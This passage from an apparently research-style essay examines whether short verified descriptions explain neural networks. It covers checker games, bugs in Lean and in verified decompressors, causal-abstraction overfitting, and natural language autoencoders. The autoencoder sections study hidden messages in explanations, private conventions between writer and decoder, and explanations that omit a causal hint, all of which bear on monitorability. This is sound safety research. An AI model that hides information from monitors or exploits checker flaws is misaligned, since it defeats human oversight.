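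Lotfi and colleagues also tested priors that depend on part of the training data, which is allowed if the bound uses only the rest. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, this lowered the guaranteed error from 58.2% to 16.6%. But they got the best results by leaving the model unchanged after fitting the prior. The prior already contained the trained network, just as a custom language can already contain the rule. The guarantee is valid, but they point out that it doesn't explain any of the learning that went into the prior.

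A recent theorem shows how much an unfixed prior can add to the length of a description. The earlier *PAC-MDL Bounds* (Blum and Langford, 2003) relates the bits needed to communicate labels to bounds on test error. It fixes the prior before a random split divides the labelled examples into a training set and a test set. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a prior that depends on which examples land in the training set, which is legitimate because the description includes the split.

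With five training and five test examples, there are 252 possible splits, so naming one takes about 8 bits. Counting those bits removes the whole guarantee. Suppose a model gets five of the ten labels wrong. The chance that all five are in the test set is 1 in 252, and once the bits are counted, the theorem can rule out only events less likely than that. It therefore allows a model to be right on every training example and wrong on every test example. The same calculation works for any number of examples. In experiments, Yang and colleagues' complexity measure tracked the gap between training and test error, with a correlation of 0.92 on CIFAR-10, but their bound doesn't explain why.

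### Two submissions for the adding network

Suppose the checker has published the procedure and the hash of the 100 digits, and the baseline is a lookup table of 333 bits. An honest explainer submits the 40-bit rule, followed by seven bits for the number of exceptions and 30 for the three exceptions. The file is 77 bits long instead of the ideal 76 because it has to use whole bits. The decoder stops after the last bit, well within its step limit. The hash of the output matches the published one, so the checker records a saving of 256 bits.

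A second explainer designs a language with a three-bit instruction for "add the digits and keep the last digit of the sum", and claims a length of 40 bits. The checker's decoder doesn't have this instruction, so the submission fails unless it includes a definition in the reference language.

| Part of the submission | Honest | Custom language, as claimed | Custom language, as counted |
|---|---|---|---|
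| Definition of the instruction | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Rule | 40 | 3 | 3 |
| Number of exceptions | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Exceptions | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Total bits | 77 | 40 | 80 |

The custom language makes the description three bits longer. Moving the exceptions into the language as well doesn't help, because the definition would then take 77 bits and the instruction at least one more.

The result would be different if the checker had published 1,000 languages before the network existed and one of them happened to have this instruction. The second explainer would need ten bits to name the language, which would bring the total to 50 bits. The saving of 283 bits would then be real evidence. The honest explainer would also need ten bits to name a language, but could switch to the better one.

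### How far to trust the decoder

A decoder's definition can fit into 232 bits, as the interpreter for binary lambda calculus does. The software that runs it is much larger, and a mistake there could undermine the score. A mistake that garbles the decoder's output is harmless because the output will fail the comparison, but the dangerous ones let a submission read data it shouldn't have access to or alter the program that counts the bits.

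Formal verification can rule out mistakes by proving that a program has certain properties on every input. *An implementation of Deflate in Coq* (Senjak and Hofmann, 2016) does this for Deflate, the compression method in gzip and ZIP files, using Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs and is now called Rocq. The paper proves that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. It also proves that a stream of bits has at most one beginning that is a valid message, and that this message has only one meaning. A checker needs this second property to know where to stop counting bits.

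Their proof depends on a formal specification of Deflate, which nobody can prove correct. In an early version, they misread a detail in the standard's table of lengths. They also had to trust the translation of their program into Haskell and the Haskell compiler, and they didn't verify the gzip header they added for testing. Their decompressor was slow, taking over five minutes on a text of 152,089 bytes and 44 minutes on a spreadsheet of about a megabyte.

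AI has since made such proofs take much less work. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, Leo de Moura, the chief architect of Lean, describes how Claude converted the compression library zlib to Lean with little human guidance. The main theorem of the new library, lean-zip, is that decompressing compressed data returns the original, at every compression level and for all data under a gigabyte. The theorem therefore covers only files that lean-zip's own compressor produced, while a checker also has to handle files that an adversary wrote by hand.

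*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes testing lean-zip on such files. A Claude agent ran 105.8 million automatically generated tests and found no memory errors in the verified code. But a 156-byte ZIP file that listed the size of its contents as several exabytes could crash the program, because nobody had verified the code that reads ZIP headers. A similar file exposed an error in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. The runtime adds 24 bytes to the requested amount of memory. For a request close to 2^64 bytes, the sum wraps around, so the program reserves only about 23 bytes and then tries to read a vast amount of data into them.

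A 156-byte attack takes 1,248 bits. It would be useless against the adding network, whose whole table takes only 333 bits, but its length would be negligible in a claim about gigabytes of activations.

Other projects have also verified only parts of a decompressor. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) covers C functions from the library behind the xz format, but not the container format or the encoders. The work found an operation on a null pointer whose result the C standard doesn't define. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes a Zstandard decompressor written in Lean, which is ten times slower than the standard one. Language models took about 20 minutes to prove that the program's decoding tables are well formed, including that each symbol has exactly one way to reach each next state.

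Proof checkers have had errors too. With the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, Patrick Hulin found a bug in Lean's kernel, the small part that checks every step of a proof. Lean (2026) released a fix on July 22, 2026. Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. Lean accepted it because of a different bug. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* reports that the developers pushed a fix within an hour of receiving a small example. Comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for proofs from untrusted sources, also failed to catch this bug. The independent checker nanoda didn't have the same bug, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both the bug in Lean and an unrelated one in nanoda.

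Even a correct proof may not apply to the program that runs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a Lean function that extracts part of a text. For a position far beyond the end of the text, the function's logical definition gives an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole text. Anyone who told Lean to trust compiled code could use this contradiction to prove any statement. A proof about a decoder likewise covers its logical definition, not the compiled version that the checker runs.

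Someone also has to read the theorem's statement and definitions. In *Aligning Information Theory and Formal Verification* (2026), an AI proved a theorem using a weaker definition than the researchers intended, and Lean accepted it because the proof was valid. Good organisation can keep this reading short. *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* (2026) covers a large proof in analysis but puts all the definitions and statements a reader has to audit into 170 lines.

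The safest design for checking a compression claim is a very simple reference machine with two independent implementations, each running without access to the target data. Kumar's proof shows that one submission can still attack both implementations, so isolating them from the data matters as much as the proofs.

### An arbitrary code that everyone adapts to

Someone still has to choose the reference language, and the choice is arbitrary, but this doesn't weaken the evidence that the data have structure. An unsuitable language will make the checker reject some good explanations, but it won't make random data easier to compress. The exact number of bits is still arbitrary, and so is the ranking of two explanations whose bit counts are close.

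Explainers will also optimise against whatever code the checker picks. The checker wants this as long as they are looking for shorter descriptions of the same data. It becomes a problem when the procedure measures the wrong thing, for instance when squared error penalises a harmless shift of all ten scores more than a swap of the top two. The checker will want to correct such faults after seeing how explainers exploit them, but a correction made then can depend on the data, so it should apply only to later networks.

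A fixed language may also penalise a good explanation that uses unfamiliar concepts, since the explainer has to define each one, so a rejection is weak evidence against an explanation. Each concept needs defining only once. In the example with the three-bit instruction, one use takes 43 bits instead of 40, but two uses take 46 instead of 80. A useful concept has many chances to recur in a large network, but in a small one it may never save as many bits as its definition takes.

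The checker can reduce this penalty by keeping a library of definitions from earlier submissions. Naming one of 1,024 entries takes ten bits, and each doubling of the library adds one more. The counting bound still holds because the definitions are older than the next network. To preserve the bound, the checker has to refuse new entries from anyone who has already studied that network.

### Scoring under several languages

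To depend less on one language, the checker could score each claim under several and accept only savings larger than the length of the translators between them. Using several languages works well if the checker reports the smallest saving. No log2 N penalty is then needed, because nobody is picking the most favourable result. Someone who builds the network's answers into one language gains nothing unless the others contain them too.

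Requiring the saving to exceed the length of the translators is too strict for small networks. If the reference language is binary lambda calculus and the second language is C, the saving has to exceed 5,200 bits, the length of the interpreter written in C. The adding network saves only 256 bits, so it fails the test.

But the explainer doesn't need the interpreter. The rule can be written in C as `(a+b)%10`, and if the checker's format supplies the surrounding code, those eight characters take 64 bits. With 37 bits for the exceptions, the description takes 101 bits and saves 232. The network's answers are compressible in both languages, and the checker can confirm this by asking for a submission in each. If two explanations compete, the checker can have both rewritten in every language and accept a ranking only if the order is always the same.

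The translator test becomes easy to pass as the data grow. A network that adds modulo m has m² input pairs, and its lookup table takes m² × log2 m bits, while the rule grows by only a few bits as m increases. For m = 100, the table takes about 66,000 bits, so a rule with few exceptions saves more than the length of the C translator. For m = 200, the table takes about 306,000 bits, and the saving exceeds the 163,654 bits of the Lisp interpreter. For claims of that size, a single submission is enough, and the checker can calculate the guaranteed saving in any other language by subtracting the translator's length.

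The result still depends on which languages the checker chooses. If all of them have an instruction for remainders, as C does, they will all favour explanations that use arithmetic. One extremely verbose language can also make every small claim fail, because the smallest saving will always be in that language. If the checker publishes the length in each language along with the smallest saving, readers can see whether a claim failed in every language or only one.

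## Does a verified short description explain the network?

A checker who accepts the 76-bit description of the adding network knows that it reproduces all 100 answers, and that a saving of this size almost never happens by chance. To understand the network, a person also has to be able to read the description and learn from it how the network gets its answers.

### Readable explanations can take more bits

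A well-compressed file looks random, because the explainer could use any visible pattern to shorten it further. This is not a problem if the file decodes into something readable. For example, a language model's code can store "Add the digits and keep the last digit of the sum" in about 49 bits, which are unreadable until they are decoded.

An explainer can make an explanation harder to understand by shortening it. Programmers who compete to write the smallest program use one-letter names and make one piece of code do several unrelated jobs. The 232-bit interpreter for binary lambda calculus is complete and correct, but few people would learn the language from it. Under a score that counts only bits, it still ranks above a longer version with helpful names and comments.

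Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a second requirement, independent additivity. If z is a list of feature activations, z_i is the part that belongs to feature i, and e gives the explanation, the requirement is

e(z) ≈ Σ e(z_i)

Explanations in words are usually added by joining them, so "big", "blue" and "ball" become "big blue ball". A reader can then study the features one at a time. If explanations couldn't be combined this way, the reader might also have to learn how features interact, and 25,000 features form about 312 million pairs.

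An ordinary sparse autoencoder satisfies the requirement because each active feature adds its own direction to the reconstruction. A nonlinear decoder generally doesn't, because one feature's effect can depend on all the others. Ayonrinde and colleagues also allow features arranged in trees, where a child can be active only if its parent is. If "animal" is active on 10% of tokens and "bird" on 20% of those, coding "bird" separately takes 0.141 bits per token, but coding it only when "animal" is active takes 0.072.

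Independent additivity rules out some shorter codes, so it can make a description longer. It also doesn't guarantee that anyone can understand the individual parts. Ayonrinde and colleagues treat the features themselves as the explanation, but they note that someone should still put each one into words.

Even measures of simplicity can disagree. *Evaluating Explanations* distinguishes description length from parsimony, the number of entities an explanation assumes. The adding network's lookup table could count as one entity and the rule with its three exceptions as four, so the table would be simpler by parsimony despite being more than four times as long. The paper notes that it's often unclear what counts as an entity.

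### The same answers from different mechanisms

The shortest description of the outputs of ARC's circuit is "TRUE". That description would fit any other circuit that always outputs TRUE, and it leaves out that one half of this circuit negates the other.

The 76 bits for the adding network have the same limitation. A network that had memorised all 100 answers, including the three mistakes, would get the same description as one that really adds. To distinguish them, the explainer has to describe something inside the network.

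Bushnaq and colleagues ask whether the short description should be of the activations, the parameters or the computation. Consider a layer that copies 768 numbers unchanged. At seven bits per number, a plain record of its activations takes 5,376 bits for every token. Its weights form an identity matrix, which a method like theirs would have to build from at least 768 subcomponents, because each subcomponent responds to only one direction. Yet the layer's computation is just copying its input. Someone who looked for the shortest description of the activations or the weights could miss how simple the layer is.

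Their method favours subcomponents that are simple and rarely needed, but they have no reason to believe these are the best proxies for a simple computation. They say the field lacks a principled measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is. They also haven't yet explained how subcomponents interact at the network's nonlinear steps, so they call their accounts of the model's behaviour incomplete.

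More than one explanation may remain even after researchers look inside the network. *Evaluating Explanations* describes two research teams that studied the same algorithmic task and explained the same model. Both explanations seemed valid, but they proposed incompatible mechanisms.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

We can test a proposed mechanism by changing an intermediate value and checking whether the network responds as the algorithm would. Suppose we think the adding network computes the full sum and then keeps only the last digit. For 7 + 8, the full sum is 15, so the algorithm returns 5. If we replace the 15 with the 6 from 2 + 4, it returns 6. If some part of the network's activations stores the sum, copying that part from the run on 2 + 4 into the run on 7 + 8 should make the network return 6 too.

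This kind of test is part of a framework called causal abstraction. The stored value may be spread over many neurons, so researchers first apply an alignment map, an invertible function that turns a layer's activations into new variables. They swap some of these variables between runs and convert the result back into activations. Most studies use linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear.

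Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without limits on the map, any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that solves it. The proof has four further assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- No layer loses any information about the input.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activations that lead to it.
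- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.

The first two conditions let the map work like a lookup table. Since the activations identify the input, the map can determine the value the algorithm would compute and put it in the variables to be swapped. After the swap, the inverse map can choose activations that lead to the algorithm's answer. The match then comes from the map, regardless of what the network was doing. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of "extreme overfitting". The theorem doesn't establish whether anyone could learn such a map from limited data, or whether it would work on new inputs.

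Experiments by Sutter and colleagues suggest that this is often possible in practice. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and must continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm first determines the order in which the names appear. With a nonlinear map, Pythia models with random weights passed 100% of the swap tests on held-out examples, although they couldn't do the task. But on another task, one algorithm stayed near 50% accuracy with every kind of map, which the researchers attribute to the nonlinear map being too small.

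A description-length score would count the map as part of the explanation:

L(algorithm) + L(map) + L(test results that the algorithm gets wrong)

The largest model tested, with 410 million weights, has 1,024 activations at each position. If a single direction stores the order of the names, the explainer can state it with 1,024 numbers, or 7,168 bits at seven bits each. Each test has two possible answers, so a correct prediction saves one bit, and it takes about 7,200 tests to save as many bits as the description uses. The description of a nonlinear map has to include the weights of all its layers, so it needs many more tests.

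Counting the map's length would also help distinguish trained networks from random ones. For the same model, a map with eight layers gave near-perfect results before training began and at every stage afterward. Maps with one or two layers reached that level only later in training. If the code adds length for each layer of the map, the trained network therefore has a shorter explanation than the random one.

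The code still determines how much shorter the description of a linear map is than that of a nonlinear one. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. The same dispute arose earlier over probes, which are small models trained to read a variable from activations. In 2020, Voita and Titov proposed choosing probes by description length, but Sutter and colleagues say the dispute was never settled. Fixing a code in advance makes the score definite, but it builds in an assumption about how networks store information. If a network stores a value nonlinearly, a code that gives linear maps shorter descriptions will give the correct explanation a poor score.

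### Which bits are structure and which are noise

The checker verifies only the total number of bits in the description of the adding network, not how they are divided. The division into 40 bits for the rule and 36 for the exceptions seems to separate structure from noise, but there are other ways to divide the same total.

| What counts as the model | Model | Remaining data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
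| An interpreter that both sides already have | 0 | 76 | 76 |
| The addition rule | 40 | 36 | 76 |
| The rule and its three exceptions | 76 | 0 | 76 |

Sophistication is an attempt to measure only the structure. Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues (2017), in *Sophistication vs Logical Depth*, define it as the complexity of the simplest function that gives a two-part description within some margin of the shortest. Finzi and colleagues give a version in which the model is a set S that contains the data x. S must be as simple as possible, and x must look like a random member of it:

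K(x | S) > log2 |S| − c

K(x | S) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given S, and c is the margin. For the adding network, S could be the set of all tables that differ from addition in exactly three places. S has about 118 million members, so log2 |S| is 26.8. If the three mistakes follow no pattern, specifying the network's table within S takes about that many bits, and S qualifies. If they all involve the digit 7, the table isn't typical of S, and a smaller set fits better.

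The result depends on the reference language, as K does, and on c, since a larger margin admits simpler sets. *Two Problems for Sophistication* (Bloem, de Rooij and Adriaans, 2015) argues that fundamental problems make many existing definitions unsound, and suggests that there may be no objective way to measure the structure in a single string.

Even with a fixed definition, nobody can calculate sophistication in general. Finzi and colleagues note that a string with high sophistication must also have high Kolmogorov complexity, so by Chaitin's theorem no formal system can prove that a particular string's sophistication is above a certain amount. Bauwens proved a stronger result for two variants, m-sophistication and coarse sophistication. A program that runs forever and only raises its estimate, or only lowers it, can't approximate either variant, even if we allow a large error.

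Finzi and colleagues avoid some of these problems by limiting the observer's computing time. Their measure, epiplexity, applies to a random source of data X. Among all programs that can compute probabilities for X and generate samples within T steps, they choose the program P that minimises

|P| + E[log2 1/P(X)]

The first term, the length of the program, is the epiplexity. The second is the time-bounded entropy, the average number of bits needed to encode the data given the program. The time limit also excludes the interpreter in the first row of the table for all but the smallest cases, because a program that computes the probability of some data under that model would have to find all the shorter programs that print the data.

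The division between structure and noise now depends on T. Suppose a secure pseudorandom generator stretches a random 256-bit seed into a million bits. Someone with unlimited time can describe the output with the generator and the seed. Finzi and colleagues proved that, for an observer limited to polynomial time, such output has almost maximal entropy and almost no structure, so in this example it counts as about a million bits of noise.

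More computing time can also reduce the amount of structure an observer learns. In Conway's Game of Life, simple rules determine how cells on a grid change. An observer with enough time can simulate these rules, but one with less time does better by learning which shapes appear and how they move, which takes a longer program.

Fixing the machine and the time limit makes the division definite but not always stable. If we treat the adding network's table as a source that always produces the same data, the last two rows of the table are tied at 76 bits. Finzi and colleagues break ties in favour of the smaller program, so the epiplexity is 40 bits. But if the explainer could write the exceptions into the program using one bit less, the epiplexity would jump to 75 bits, although the network and its answers would be the same.

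### Adding a cost for the reader

Epiplexity limits how much an observer can compute, but it doesn't account for what a human reader already understands. Gauderis and colleagues include this in their compositional description length. They treat a network as a diagram of components joined by wires, and add three lengths:

L(wiring) + Σ L(component) + L(interpretation)

The first two make up the structural cost, which depends only on the network and the chosen diagram. The third covers relating the components to concepts the reader has.

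They also require the explanation to be detailed enough to reconstruct what each component does, within a tolerance. "TRUE" would fail this test for ARC's circuit, because it doesn't specify what any gate computes.

Shortening the description of a network's structure reduces the total number of bits only if it saves more bits than it adds to the interpretation. Suppose an explainer replaces one block that takes 3,000 bits with two components of 1,200 bits each and 100 bits of wiring. The structural description is now 500 bits shorter. If the new components take 300 more bits to interpret, the total falls by 200. If they take 700 more, the total rises by 200, and the structurally simpler diagram is a worse explanation.

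This condition follows from comparing the two totals. Gauderis and colleagues also prove that the total is an upper bound on the length of the shortest description of the explanation. Their third result is that an explainer can safely ignore the reader's part of the total and minimise only the structural part if the code ranks diagrams in the same order as the reader would, so that a structurally shorter diagram is never harder to interpret.

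None of these results shows that any actual code has this property. Gauderis and colleagues suggest using a code that gives short descriptions to diagrams we expect people to understand, such as sparse or hierarchical ones. Their motivation is the weak principle of explanatory optimism, a conjecture that, roughly, people can understand most of the important behaviour of a system that has learned to explain its subject. The formal results don't depend on this conjecture.

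Gauderis and colleagues would take the absence of a simpler diagram under such a code as a sign that the hope was mistaken for that network. But an explainer can't easily show that none exists, because short descriptions are hard to find. Gauderis and colleagues also cite a theorem that any efficiently computable function can be built from a manageable number of small parts, which suggests that the wiring needn't become enormous. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find those parts or show whether a trained network uses them.

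### English descriptions scored by reconstruction

Another way to keep explanations readable is to require them to be in English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model, the verbaliser, to write a short text about an activation vector, and a second copy, the reconstructor, to recover the vector from the text alone. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) says that an English description "takes the place of the code".

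The score is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction explains, and it reached 0.6 to 0.8 after training. It doesn't directly reward true or readable text. Training starts both models on summaries written by Claude and penalises the verbaliser for drifting too far from its starting point. In early experiments without the summaries, some runs produced garbled text even as the score improved.

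An explanation has plenty of room for a hidden message. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes experiments on Qwen2.5-7B with explanations of up to 150 tokens. The model's vocabulary has about 152,000 tokens, so an explanation of that length could carry up to 2,580 bits, whereas ordinary English of the same length, about 600 characters, carries roughly 600 bits.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden information by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The reconstruction score fell only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. This is good evidence that the wording and order contained little hidden information.

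Changing the explanation's meaning also had some of the expected effects. When Claude was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", the researchers replaced rabbits with mice in the explanation. They converted both versions into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. At a high enough strength, this changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

However, a text can support a good reconstruction even if most of its claims are false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* compares an autoencoder trained in the usual way with one whose practice texts Claude had deliberately filled with false statements. The first explained 70% of the variance and the second 68%. Claude judged only 0.7% of the second autoencoder's claims plausible, compared with 7.6% of the first's, which had fallen from 21% during training.

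One possible reason is that a few correct details account for most of the score. Claude usually quoted the last words of the passage correctly even when everything else was invented, and an autoencoder trained only on the paragraph about the last token still explained 67%. Another is that the false statements vary with the passage in a pattern that the reconstructor can learn, in which case the text carries information beyond its plain meaning.

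*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no reconstruction score can rule out such private meanings. Suppose the verbaliser always writes "French" for Russian and "Russian" for French, and the reconstructor swaps them back. The score stays the same, but a human reader gets the wrong language. Paraphrasing or translating the text would preserve the swap, so a small drop in score under those tests doesn't rule it out.

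Counting bits wouldn't expose the swap either if the two words have equally long codewords. For a compression claim, the checker prevents this by fixing the decoder before anyone writes the explanation. These autoencoders train the writer and decoder together, which can produce a private convention between them.

Denamganaï checked for private conventions by giving the explanations to a reconstructor that hadn't trained with the model that wrote them. For Qwen2.5-7B, this outside reconstructor did as well as the original one at choosing between true and false accounts of a conversation. For Gemma-3-12B, the original reconstructor did better on some tests, which suggests that it and the explaining model had developed their own conventions.

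Private conventions were not the main obstacle for readers. In these tests, 0% means no better than with shuffled evidence, and 100% means a perfect ranking. Readers of the Qwen explanations could often tell which conversation an account described, scoring 58% to 74%. A language model judge that had to pick the true account from fluent alternatives with one or two altered claims scored only 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. When given the conversation itself, the judge scored 92% to 100%.

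The explanations can still contain information that a model doesn't report when asked. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to determine a blogger's age group, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's author. With almost every wording of the question, it did better when it read explanations of its own activations than when it read the original text.

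More training didn't always make the explanations more useful. All of Bazzani and Mossing's measures improved over the first 100 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the explanations became less informative about the period of a book and about the model's method for solving maths problems. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details which help with reconstruction replace details which help a human investigator. For example, an explanation that repeated the original passage word for word would allow a good reconstruction without describing what the model was doing with the passage.

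Rewarding true statements helped. But when Bazzani and Mossing did this throughout training, the explanations became vague and full of hedges, so they limited it to the last 50 steps.

Denamganaï also tested whether the explanations would reveal if a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, which the conversation alone doesn't settle. Running the model again without the hint showed whether the hint had caused the answer. A linear probe could find this information in the activations of both models, but the explanations never mentioned the hint.
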